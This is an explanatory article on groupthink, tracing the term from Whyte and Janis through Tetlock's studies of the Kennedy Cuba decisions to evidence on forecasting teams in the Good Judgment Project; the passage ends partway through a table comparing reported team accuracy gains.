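# "Groupthink" in forecasting: Janis's idea in Superforecasting and on LessWrong

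## What is groupthink, and where does the term come from?

Groupthink is a failure of judgment in which the members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis made the idea famous in the early 1970s, when he used it to explain a series of disastrous American foreign-policy decisions. It has since spread to business schools, armies and forecasting. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political prediction, and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss it in *Superforecasting* (2015), when they ask whether people who forecast world events should work in teams. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, use it alongside other ideas about how beliefs spread through a group.

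### Whyte's word and Janis's theory

The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" nineteen years before Janis used it, though most textbooks credit Janis with both the word and the theory. Whyte (1952), in *Groupthink*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, presented the word as his own and admitted that it was loaded.

Whyte was attacking "a rationalized conformity", an openly argued philosophy that the group's values are morally right as well as convenient. He did not object to instinctive conformity, which he wrote had always existed. He thought the philosophy rested on the beliefs that ethics are relative, that good behavior is whatever keeps the group in harmony, and that "scientific" techniques can produce that harmony. One of his examples was the bestselling novel *The Caine Mutiny*, in which a naval officer relieves an incompetent captain during a typhoon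 and saves the ship, but the protagonist later concludes that the officer was wrong to do it. Whyte was alarmed by how many readers and critics agreed with the protagonist.

Janis used the same word for something else in *Groupthink*, a 1971 article for *Psychology Today*. He defined it as the way people think when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that it pushes aside realistic appraisal of their options. People in such a group don't need a theory in favor of conformity. The characters in the *Caine* story see clearly that the captain is unfit, and the moral is that they should obey him anyway, whereas Janis's groups never see the problem.

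Janis modeled the word on the invented official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which includes "doublethink", and said he intended the sinister overtone. Whyte also mentioned Orwell's novel, but only as a speculation about rule by a trained elite. He did not say whether the novel suggested the word to him.

A small body of research examines how Whyte dropped out of the story. Pol, Bridgman and Cummings (2022), in *The forgotten 'immortalizer'*, argue that Whyte's ideas were overwritten by a history in which Janis's were more useful. A thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, *William H. Whyte Jr*, adds that Whyte moved away from the term and recast the idea as "the organization man", while management scholars lost interest in the questions about conformity that he and his contemporaries had asked. Somewhat ironically, Janis came from the field of group dynamics,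 a term Whyte had listed among the catchphrases of the trend that worried him.

### From cohesive group to bad decision

Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink* traces the theory to a seminar Janis gave on the psychology of small groups. He had been reading about the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and wondered how able advisers had accepted such a poor plan. He thought they might have behaved like the ordinary citizens in his research, who tended to seek agreement when they felt strong solidarity.

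Janis developed the idea in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), which he revised in 1982, by comparing four fiascos with two successes. The fiascos were the Bay of Pigs, the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the decision to push into North Korea in 1950, and the escalation in Vietnam. The successes were the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which he thought the group had searched for information and examined several options critically. Psychologists call this alternative to groupthink vigilant decision making.

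The theory describes a causal chain. Certain conditions make a group prone to seek agreement, and the drive to agree produces visible symptoms. These symptoms go with specific defects in how the group decides, and those defects make a good outcome less likely. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the chain.

The conditions for groupthink come in three kinds. The first is cohesiveness, meaning how strongly members are attached to the group and want to stay in it. The second is faults in the organization: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no habit of working methodically, and its members share a background and an ideology. The third is the situation, which puts members under stress from an outside threat with little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's, or lowers their self-esteem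 through recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma. According to Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), Janis's 1972 book named only cohesiveness, isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, and lack of method. Janis added shared ideology and outside stress after studying the Watergate cover-up, and low self-esteem in the 1982 edition.

To explain why stress should make people agree, Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, point to an account that Janis developed with the psychologist Leon Mann in 1977. A person who faces a painful choice may cope by not looking at it closely. He searches for less information, forgets selectively, distorts the meaning of warnings and finds reasons to carry on. Janis and Mann called this defensive avoidance and regarded groupthink as a collective form of it. Janis thought moral discomfort made it worse, because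 the harsher the policy, the more each member relies on the group to go on feeling like a decent person, and the harder it is for him to break with the group.

Janis listed eight symptoms, which he later sorted into three types. Most of the examples below are his own, from Pearl Harbor and Vietnam.

| Type | Symptom | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the group | Illusion of invulnerability | Members laugh off danger. Told that the Navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, the admiral at Pearl Harbor joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland near Honolulu. |
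| | Belief in the group's own morality | Members do not ask whether the plan is right. |
| Closed-mindedness | Collective rationalization | Members explain warnings away. Some officials expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks; if it did not, another four weeks would. |
| | Stereotypes of outsiders | Members think the enemy too weak, stupid or evil to take seriously. |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Self-censorship | Doubters keep quiet and play down their own doubts. |
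| | Illusion of unanimity | Everyone takes silence for consent. |
| | Direct pressure on dissenters | President Johnson greeted one doubting aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". |
| | Mindguards | Some members keep unwelcome information away from the rest. |

Janis coined "mindguard" as a play on "bodyguard". A mindguard protects the leader and colleagues from facts or opinions that might disturb their confidence, much as a bodyguard protects the leader from physical attack. A member can take on the role without being assigned it. By Janis's account, Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard before the Bay of Pigs when he took a doubting adviser aside and told him that the President had made up his mind.

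A group with most of these symptoms tends to decide badly. It considers few alternatives, often only two, and gives little thought to its goals. It does not reexamine the risks of the option it favors or reconsider the ones it rejected. It consults few experts, favors facts that support its view, and makes no plan for things going wrong. Janis claimed only that deciding this way makes success less likely, and such a group can still succeed by luck.

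Cohesiveness is the most important condition in Janis's theory. He offered his main principle half in jest, as a companion to Parkinson's law (the quip that work expands to fill the time available). It says that the more amiability and team spirit there is in a policy-making group, the greater the danger to independent critical thinking. Aldag and Fuller describe cohesiveness in the model as "necessary but not sufficient", and Janis thought that a group with clear roles and a tradition of critical inquiry would probably decide better than any of its members alone. Still, the theory would be undermined if close groups were no more prone to groupthink than loose ones, and Esser's review reports weak support for a link between cohesiveness and groupthink.

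It is also unclear what kind of conformity Janis had in mind. He noted that people who feel accepted by a group are less afraid of being punished for speaking out, so fear should fall as cohesiveness rises. He said that an inner compulsion to avoid disunity grows instead, leading members to sincerely believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Yet some of his symptoms look much like fear, or at least like tact. An adviser who writes down his objections and then sits silent through the meeting, for example, has not come to believe in the plan. The distinction matters in practice because a secret ballot would reveal the views of people who are keeping quiet, while people who have talked themselves into agreement would still vote for the plan.

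Janis's remedies cover both possibilities. Rose lists nine from the 1982 edition. The leader should invite criticism and avoid stating a preference at the start. Separate groups under different leaders should work on the same question in parallel. Outside experts should challenge the members, and someone should play devil's advocate at every meeting. The rest include splitting into subgroups, discussing the matter with trusted colleagues outside the group, studying a rival's warning signals, and holding a "second-chance" meeting before the decision becomes final. The role of devil's advocate should rotate. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, told Yale Alumni Magazine that when one person is always the critic, colleagues discount whatever that person says. Janis cautioned that his remedies were hypothetical.

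### Forecasting tournaments and the trouble with teams

Janis worked backwards from a handful of famous decisions whose outcomes he already knew. That makes it hard to tell a bad process from bad luck. A forecasting tournament provides many questions, many groups, and a score for each, which his cases lacked.

In a forecasting tournament, organizers ask questions with a definite answer and a deadline, such as whether a certain government will fall before the end of the year. Competitors answer with probabilities, which they can revise as news comes in. After the deadline, the organizers score the forecasts against what happened. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran such a tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which research teams competed to forecast world events most accurately. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands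 of volunteers, combined their forecasts, and won. It called the top 2% of its forecasters in a given year "superforecasters".

The contest used the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who devised it for weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, take the difference between what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not) and the probability the forecaster gave it. Square the differences and add them up. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance has also given its not happening 40%, so if the event happens the score is

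(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.72. Lower scores are better: a perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 every time.

Because errors are squared, overconfidence can worsen a forecaster's score severely, and she gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 60% and reports 60%, she expects a score of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. If she reports 90% instead, she scores 0.02 when she is right but 1.62 when she is wrong, and her expected score worsens to 0.66. A group that talks itself into certainty will therefore score worse over enough questions.

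The project's organizers had to decide whether their volunteers should talk to each other. Working in teams can improve everyone's forecasts because members pool what they know. One might have read the local press, another might know how often similar governments have fallen, and a third might spot a mistake in the reasoning.

The case against rests on how a crowd forecast combines many people's probabilities into one, for example by taking the average or the median. Suppose the best probability anyone could give on the available evidence is 70%, and three people say 80%, 55% and 75%. Their errors are +10, −15 and +5 points, so the average is 70%. Real errors rarely cancel exactly, but if they are independent, the error in the average shrinks as the crowd grows. If all three had read the same misleading article and said 85%, averaging would not have reduced their error.

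A standard formula from statistics puts numbers on this. If each of *n* forecasters has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), the typical error of the average is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ).

If 25 people each have a typical error of 20 points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by only 4 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about 11.5. Adding more people hardly helps, since the error of even an enormous crowd would stay near 11.

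Suppose the 25 people now talk to one another, and discussion cuts the typical individual error from 20 points to 15 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, because they now share arguments and sources. The average is then off by about 10.8 points. That is far worse than the fully independent crowd, even though each member has improved. But people who follow the same news were never fully independent, and the result is slightly better than that of the crowd whose errors already had a correlation of 0.3. These figures are invented, and small changes in them reverse the answer, so the organizers could not settle by reasoning alone whether discussion helps.

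Groupthink would be the worst case for a team because it takes away both advantages. Members censor themselves instead of sharing what they know, and their wish to agree leads them to make the same mistake. People can also make the same mistake without wanting to agree, as in an information cascade, where they sensibly copy those who decided before them.

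## What does Superforecasting take from Kennedy's two Cuban crises, and does research support it?

Tetlock and Gardner open "Superteams", their chapter on working in groups, with two of Janis's cases. In April 1961 President Kennedy and his advisers approved the disastrous landing at the Bay of Pigs. Eighteen months later nearly the same people had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and they resolved the crisis without war. Since the people had hardly changed, Tetlock and Gardner credit the way they worked together for the better outcome. They write that "the group is its own animal", meaning that who belongs to a group is only part of what makes it wise or foolish.

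This would be good news for anyone organizing a forecasting team, because procedures are easier to change than people. But one before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for it. Tetlock had helped test Janis's theory three times before the book appeared, and his results support some parts of the story much better than others.

### The same advisers under new rules

The CIA had trained about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Guatemala to invade Cuba and start a guerrilla war against Fidel Castro. No American soldiers would land with them, and the bombers supporting them would be unmarked, so that the US government could deny its part. In January 1961 the *New York Times* described the training camp on its front page. The planners worried about this but went ahead. The exiles landed on April 17 and soon faced some 20,000 Cuban soldiers, who killed or captured nearly all of them.

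Kennedy's group questioned the plan so little that it did not notice when the fallback stopped being workable. If the landing failed, the exiles were to escape into the Escambray Mountains and fight on from there. An earlier version of the plan had them landing near the foot of the mountains, but the planners then moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, more than 80 miles away across swamp and jungle. Losing the fallback did not change the chance of success, but it made failure far worse. An adviser who gave the landing a one-in-three chance might reasonably have backed it if the exiles could retreat to the mountains, but opposed it if failure meant capture or death.

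Kennedy ordered an inquiry, which blamed a lack of skepticism among his advisers. He kept the advisers and changed how they met. He brought in outsiders, who had no stake in earlier discussions and could ask pointed questions. He suspended rank, so that a junior official could challenge a senior one. He told his brother Robert and his special counsel, Theodore Sorensen, to challenge everything, so that they could criticize without looking disloyal. (In 1961 Robert Kennedy had told a doubter to keep quiet.) The president also left the room at times, so that his advisers could argue without watching for his reaction. In the book's account he began the missile crisis in favor of an air strike but kept this to himself, which gave the group a chance to come up with something better. The group chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

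### What else changed between 1961 and 1962

The two crises differed in more than procedure. In April 1961 Kennedy had been president for less than three months, and he had inherited the invasion plan from the previous administration. The officials who vouched for the plan had also built it. In October 1962 nobody arrived with a finished plan, and everyone in the room remembered the failed invasion. A group may well be more careful after a recent humiliation, whatever procedure it follows.

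The comparison also depends on how the two crises ended. Elsewhere in the book, Tetlock and Gardner warn against judging a decision by its outcome, a habit they call "both popular and pernicious." A poker player who bets foolishly and draws the right card has still bet foolishly. Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that Kennedy's group did not know about, so the same careful discussion could have ended in catastrophe, and textbooks would then probably present the missile crisis as a case of groupthink.

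Vague language, rather than groupthink, may explain part of the 1961 failure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, thought the landing had roughly a 30% chance of success, but they told Kennedy it had a "fair chance". A president could easily take that as encouragement. In that case, the remedy would have been to give him the number, and how well his advisers got along would have mattered little.

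Much of the inside story also comes from people with a reason to tell it favorably. Janis wrote that he reached his conclusion after poring over hundreds of documents, including reports of formal meetings and informal conversations. But the government had released few of its records when he wrote, and the best-known accounts of Kennedy's White House were admiring ones by members of his circle, including Sorensen, one of the two appointed challengers.

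### Tetlock's tests of the theory

In 1979 Tetlock looked for traces of groupthink in leaders' public statements. He compared three of Janis's fiascos (the Bay of Pigs, the push into North Korea and the escalation in Vietnam) with the two successes, the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis. Based on Janis's theory, he expected leaders in the fiascos to talk about the issues more simply, and to speak more warmly of their own side and more harshly of their opponents.

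To measure simplicity, he used a coding scheme explained in Tetlock (1984), a later study of politicians. Coders check whether a speaker recognizes more than one side to the issue and whether he connects them. "Castro is a menace and must go" would score low. A speaker who added that an invasion might turn Latin America against the United States would score higher, and one who also weighed the two dangers against each other would score higher still. Coders can apply the rules without agreeing with the speaker or knowing how things turned out.

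Two of the three predictions held. Esser reports that the leaders in the groupthink cases made simpler statements about policy and more positive references to their own group, but were no more negative about their opponents. This is decent evidence that the two sets of cases differ in some way, but weaker evidence about what happened in the meetings, because politicians simplify for the public whatever they think in private, and in the Bay of Pigs case the administration was trying to hide what it was doing. The three fiascos were also military ventures, while the two successes were not, or at least stopped short of an attack. Leaders preparing for a fight may talk more simply than leaders looking for a settlement, even if their advisers have debated the decision well.

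Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, studied the groups more directly. They examined ten episodes. Five were the fiascos Janis had analyzed by then, including the Watergate cover-up, and two were his examples of success. Janis had named the other three as likely examples of groupthink but had not examined them closely: the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany in 1938 and 1939, the 1975 rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran.

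They used the Q-sort, which makes a reader's impression of a group comparable with other impressions. A coder reads a historical account, then sorts a deck of statements about how groups behave (for example, that members keep their doubts to themselves) into piles, from least to most typical of the group in the account. Each pile takes a fixed number of statements, so the coder cannot call everything typical. Peterson, Owens and Martorana (1999) describe a later version of the deck, with 100 statements, in *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research*.

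The researchers also worked out how the deck would be sorted for a perfect case of groupthink, a perfectly vigilant group, and several other kinds of good and bad decision making. They then correlated each real case with these ideal ones. A correlation near 1 means the two sorts put the statements in almost the same order, and one near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

The sorts confirmed Janis's classification of all seven of his own cases, so other writers on these events described the groups much as he did. The sorts gave less support to his hunches about new cases. The appeasement cabinet matched the groupthink pattern, but the groups behind the *Mayaguez* and Iran rescues did not.

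Both operations went badly. Forty-one American servicemen died in the *Mayaguez* operation, which included an assault on an island where the Cambodians were not holding the crew. Eight died in the Iran mission, which freed nobody. Esser lists both as confirmed cases of vigilant decision making, so they show that a group can decide carefully and still fail. They also partly answer the objection that historians who know how a story ended will describe a bad process whenever the result was bad. If the Q-sort picked up only that bias, the Iran rescue should have looked like groupthink. A 1984 study by Smith did find all eight of Janis's symptoms in the Iran decision, but Esser finds Tetlock's conclusion more persuasive because Smith's analysis was more casual. The disagreement suggests that researchers who look for a list of symptoms can easily find them.

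The 1992 study also tested Janis's causal chain with a statistical model that estimates the strength of each link, and found support for most of it. Groups with faults in their structure and procedure (such as isolation from outsiders, a leader pushing his preference, or lack of method) showed a stronger drive to agree. That drive was associated with the symptoms of groupthink, which were in turn associated with defective decisions. But cohesiveness and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to the drive to agree, and Tetlock and his colleagues suggested a simpler model without either.

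That result fits poorly with Janis's view that cohesiveness was the most important condition, and with his definition of groupthink, quoted by Tetlock and Gardner, which begins with "any small cohesive group". It fits fairly well with the lesson they draw from Kennedy, who changed the structure and procedure of his meetings and did not need to make his advisers like each other less. But the estimates come from only ten episodes, all of which Janis had picked, and a correlation across historical accounts cannot show what would have happened if the same group had followed different rules.

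A third study came closer to that question. Peterson, Owens, Tetlock and colleagues (1998) applied the Q-sort to the top managers of seven Fortune 500 companies. They compared each company's team during a period of success with its team during a period of failure, repeating the design of the Kennedy comparison seven times. Failing teams tended to resemble the groupthink pattern and successful ones the vigilant pattern. But the fit was far from perfect, and patterns drawn from other theories separated success from failure better than Janis's did. Some successful teams were close-knit and had strong, opinionated leaders, while some failing ones argued until they split into factions. A manager who followed Kennedy's rules could presumably still end up with a divided team.

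### Was the missile crisis a clean success?

The psychologist Clark McCauley thought Janis had counted two decisions as one. In a 1989 reanalysis, he pointed out that Kennedy's group quickly decided the missiles called for a tough, military response, and then carefully considered what form the response should take before choosing the blockade. McCauley classed the first decision as groupthink and the second as vigilant. Esser accepts the split and lists the missile crisis among both the groupthink cases and the vigilant ones.

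Kennedy's own recordings support this. He secretly taped many of the meetings, and on the tape of the first one, on October 16, he tells the group, "We're going to take out these missiles." So he shared his view at the start, although the book says he kept it to himself. The advisers came up with alternatives, and he changed his mind about the air strike, but their careful debate stayed within limits he had helped set on the first day.

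McCauley also counted how many of eight conditions for groupthink were present in each decision, using a list slightly different from Janis's.

| Decision | Conditions present (of 8) | Groupthink, in McCauley's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Yes |
| Vietnam escalation | 6 | Yes |
| Missile crisis: respond with force | 6 | Yes |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Yes |
| North Korea | 5 | Yes |
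| Missile crisis: choose the blockade | 5 | No |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | No |
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Yes |

The Bay of Pigs and the blockade have the same score, and Pearl Harbor has the lowest score of all. Adding up warning signs therefore does not tell a good decision from a bad one. Some conditions did better than others: isolation, a leader who promotes his own answer, and members with similar backgrounds were the best predictors. Cohesiveness predicted nothing, because all eight decisions came from cohesive groups. (This does not refute Janis's claim that cohesiveness is necessary. A condition that never varies cannot show what happens in its absence.)

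McCauley's other finding helps the book's case. He concluded that the Bay of Pigs involved compliance, meaning that some advisers publicly went along with a plan they privately did not accept. With a group like that, it made sense for Kennedy to leave the room.

Roderick Kramer, who studies organizations at Stanford, raised a more basic doubt in 1998. He reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using government records released since Janis wrote, and concluded that Janis had given too much weight to group dynamics and too little to politics. Kennedy had promised during his campaign to be tough on Castro, and he knew that cancelling a plan his predecessor had started would make him look weak. A president who accepts a military risk to avoid a political one may be weighing his options realistically, even if his generals have different options in mind.

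If Kramer is right, the Bay of Pigs may not have been a case of groupthink, and a more skeptical meeting might not have stopped it. I think the Escambray fallback is hard to explain this way, though.

Kennedy was weighing the political consequences, so he had good reason to want to know that the exiles would have no escape if the invasion failed. He would have learned this from a better discussion.

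### Which of Kennedy's changes have support?

Historical cases can't settle this because nobody can rerun the 1961 deliberations without the president in the room, but experimenters can make similar comparisons with volunteers. Won-Woo Park reviewed 16 studies of groupthink in 1990 and found that most had reported only partial support for the theory. Park also complained that each had tested only some of Janis's conditions against some of the consequences. Many of the symptoms are also private, so observers can't see them. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies in 1998 and thought it was too early to say whether the theory was valid. The experiments are more useful for judging Kennedy's changes one at a time.

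The evidence is strongest for keeping the leader's preference out of the discussion. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, volunteers played school administrators deciding what to do about an aging teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, and each member held some facts that the others lacked. Groups whose leader did not steer them proposed more solutions and brought out more of the facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference. In a 1985 experiment by Leana, groups decided the order in which to lay off six employees. Those with a directive leader discussed fewer options and tended to accept the leader's choice, although their members agreed with it less in private. This looks a lot like the compliance that McCauley saw in the Bay of Pigs. One study found that groups considered more alternatives when the leader promoted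 a favorite, but Esser judges the support for this part of the theory to be relatively consistent.

Much less evidence supports bringing in outsiders. Only one of the laboratory studies examined isolation. Its isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis would expect, but they consulted experts more often. None of the eleven studies tested an appointed challenger like Robert Kennedy or Sorensen.

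Laboratory research gave Janis's claim about cohesiveness no more support than Tetlock's historical cases did. In Leana's experiment, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesiveness and decision quality, though they found hints that cohesiveness harmed decisions in large groups held together by personal liking.

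Janis's defenders reply that a few students who have just met are a poor substitute for a president's inner circle. In 1992, Turner and colleagues tried to make some groups more cohesive by giving them labels and having members discuss what they had in common. They threatened some groups by warning that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as expected under the theory, but so did loose groups under no threat. When the experimenters gave threatened, cohesive groups an excuse for doing badly, their decisions improved. So close groups may decide badly mainly when failure would embarrass them, and an organizer can still aim for a friendly team.

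Kameda and Sugimori found in 1993 that groups required to reach unanimity made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. This result matters more to forecasters than it did to Kennedy, whose advisers had to settle on a single course of action. Forecasters don't have to agree, because each can give a separate probability and the organizer can take the median.

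## Did teams of forecasters fall into groupthink?

Teams in the Good Judgment Project do not seem to have suffered much from groupthink. Their members forecast more accurately than people who worked alone, and in the second year they also judged better how confident to be. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured accuracy and did not check the teams for Janis's symptoms. They had also designed the teams to resist conformity. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the project, calls this "anti-groupthink teaming". The results therefore apply more to carefully designed online teams than to ordinary committees.

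### Alone, watching the crowd, or in a team

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the main experiment. In September 2011, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to one of three conditions. Some forecasted alone. Others forecasted alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. The rest joined teams of up to 25 people, who shared news and criticized each other's reasoning on a website. Team members could tell each other their forecasts, but the site did not display them side by side, and each member submitted a separate probability.

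Some people in each group also received about 45 minutes of training in probability or in imagining scenarios. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) for those without this training, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Untrained forecasters, year 1 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
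| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

At first, teams were barely more accurate than people working alone, but by the last week their scores were 29% lower (lower is better). This makes sense if members gained mostly by sharing news, since news takes time to arrive. But in the second year the untrained teams were already well ahead in the first week (0.38 against 0.46), so they must have gained in other ways too. Team members also revised their forecasts slightly more often, but they were still more accurate after the researchers adjusted for this.

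Across all the questions and training groups, people who saw the crowd's forecasts beat people who worked alone, but talking with teammates helped much more. A forecaster who sees only a number can copy it, while a teammate can also explain where it came from.

Groupthink should make a team overconfident, which the researchers could check by measuring calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. In the second year, team members were better calibrated than people working alone. In both years they were also better at separating events that would happen from those that would not. This is probably the study's best evidence against groupthink, because a team with an illusion of invulnerability could share plenty of news and still be much too sure of itself.

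But the researchers taught only the team members to demand good evidence, explain their forecasts, criticize constructively and build an effective team. The experiment therefore compared working alone with working in a team that had been taught how to discuss. It doesn't show how well the teams would have done without the lessons.

Teams also did worse on some questions. One was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly how often such things had happened, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. That doesn't look much like groupthink, because anyone who reasoned well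 about a rare event would have scored badly when it happened.

### Better members, but a better crowd?

These scores all measure individual accuracy. The earlier formula for averaging errors implies that discussion can make every member of a crowd more accurate and still make the crowd's forecast worse, by making the members' errors more alike.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised this problem at a seminar Tetlock led, published as *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015). The project's statisticians had found they could improve a crowd forecast by "extremizing" it, which means pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose ten people each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each says 70%. Someone who had all ten pieces would be much surer than 70%, so the average is too low. If all ten relied on the same piece, 70% may be about right.

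In many cases, extremizing made the ordinary crowd's forecasts almost as good as the superforecasters', but it hardly helped the superforecasters, who already knew each other's arguments. Kahneman asked whether superforecasters would do better if they worked alone and statisticians then extremized their combined forecast. Tetlock answered that extremizing helped little even across several superforecaster teams that rarely communicated. Mellers added that superforecasters collectively knew more than the ordinary crowd, and that sharing information increased their knowledge further. These answers are reasonable, but neither mentioned an experiment in which superforecasters had worked alone.

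Two superforecasters who commented on a review of *Superforecasting* at Econlib (2015) described a comparison between teams and a prediction market in the tournament's fourth season. The organizers put 130 superforecasters into ten teams and another 130 into the market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the crowd forecast. Tim Minto, a member of one team, recalled that the teams' combined forecast beat the market's, but he thought three ambiguous questions accounted for the whole difference. The other superforecaster disagreed, having counted 111 questions on which the teams did better and 24 on which the market did.

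This comparison is fairer than most because both the teams and the traders were superforecasters. But traders react to each other's prices, so they were not independent either. The organizers also applied their statistical adjustments to the teams' forecasts.

### Inside the elite teams

From the second year on, the project put its superforecasters together in teams. They did far better than everyone else, with a last-week score of 0.07 in the second year, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. These scores alone don't show that working together helped, because excellent forecasters should do well even if they never speak to each other.

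Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, tried to separate the effect of the team from the talent of its members. They used data on 982 forecasters from the second and third years. The project had invited roughly the top 2% to join elite teams. Forecasters just above and just below that cutoff were about equally skilled, and a little luck on a few questions could have put either group on the other side. If those just above it do much better the following year, the invitation is the likely reason.

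Forecasters invited to join a team did better by 0.265 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely forecasters' scores on a question differ. The standard error was 0.035, so the true effect probably lies between about 0.20 and 0.33. The researchers counted everyone they invited, including people who declined, to avoid mistaking the enthusiasm of those who accepted for an effect of the team. This probably makes their estimate too low for people who joined.

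However, an invitation brought talented teammates, training and a flattering title as well as conversation. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists as an open question how well superforecasters would have done if nobody had called them "super". Also, some of the people who just missed the cutoff belonged to ordinary teams rather than working alone. The result is good evidence that joining an elite team improves a strong forecaster, but much weaker evidence about teams in general. In the same data, ordinary teams were only slightly more accurate than individuals.

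Horowitz and his colleagues also compared how much team members commented. In elite teams, the busiest member typically posted 3 to 6 times as many comments on a question as the average member. In other teams, the busiest member posted at least 8 times the average on about half the questions. In a team of twelve, that means one person wrote at least two thirds of the comments.

Janis would have worried about one dominant voice, but these people had no power over their teammates. The others may just not have bothered to post. Tetlock told the seminar that the usual problem in his teams was too little coordination rather than too much conformity. A team can miss out on what its members know through laziness as easily as through self-censorship, and counting comments can't distinguish the two.

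Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, although accuracy leveled off once about 40% of the team took part. Mellers and her colleagues found that individuals who commented more were also somewhat more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2. Keen forecasters probably comment more and research more, so neither finding shows that commenting improves accuracy.

Horowitz and his colleagues studied forecasters' comments using software that groups words which tend to appear together into topics. One topic consisted of remarks about teammates, such as thanking them or following their research. Others involved sharing sources or reasoning about probabilities. In elite teams, forecasters who combined teamwork with analysis in the same comment tended to be more accurate, but those who only mentioned teammates did not. One of the two results was statistically weak, and neither appeared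 in ordinary teams, but the pattern is sensible. In one quoted comment, a forecaster who has found no recent news follows a teammate's lead and says 55%, which is cooperative but adds little to what the team knows.

The researchers say they cannot tell whether elite teams did better because they had more information or because they analyzed it better. They suspect the two may not be separable in this setting. So they cannot say how much of the advantage, if any, came from avoiding conformity.

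Satopää and his colleagues studied the same problem with a statistical model that divides forecasting errors into three parts. Bias means forecasting too high or too low in a predictable way. Lack of information means missing evidence that bears on the outcome. Noise is scatter unrelated to the outcome, as when someone says 60% on Monday and 75% on Wednesday although nothing has happened in between. The researchers found that teams improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. According to *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, working in teams also gave forecasters more information on short-term questions and reduced their bias on long-term ones.

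When people move towards their teammates' average, their forecasts become less noisy because averaging cancels out random errors. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from members agreeing with each other more, which would improve their individual scores but not necessarily the crowd forecast.

### Were teams 23% better, or 10%?

Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. They also report that ordinary teams did about 10% better than the crowd forecast, prediction markets did about 20% better than ordinary teams, and superforecaster teams did 15% to 30% better than the markets. Kokotajlo (2019) collects these figures in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* and concludes that "X% better" means a Brier score X% lower. On that reading, if the crowd scored 0.50, ordinary teams would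 score 0.45, markets 0.36, and superforecaster teams between about 0.25 and 0.31.

The 23% and 10% figures are compatible because the first compares teams with individuals and the second compares them with a crowd forecast. A crowd forecast is usually more accurate than the typical person in the crowd, so a team has less room to improve on it.

Other accounts of the same tournament give different figures. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues estimated that teams or markets gave a gain of roughly 10% over working alone, and Medical Xpress (2015) reported about the same gain for teams over the first two years. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), writing in *Harvard Business Review*, compared all forecasters with random guessing instead.

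| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and Gardner | Teams with individuals | 23% better |
| Tetlock and Gardner | Ordinary teams with the crowd | About 10% better |
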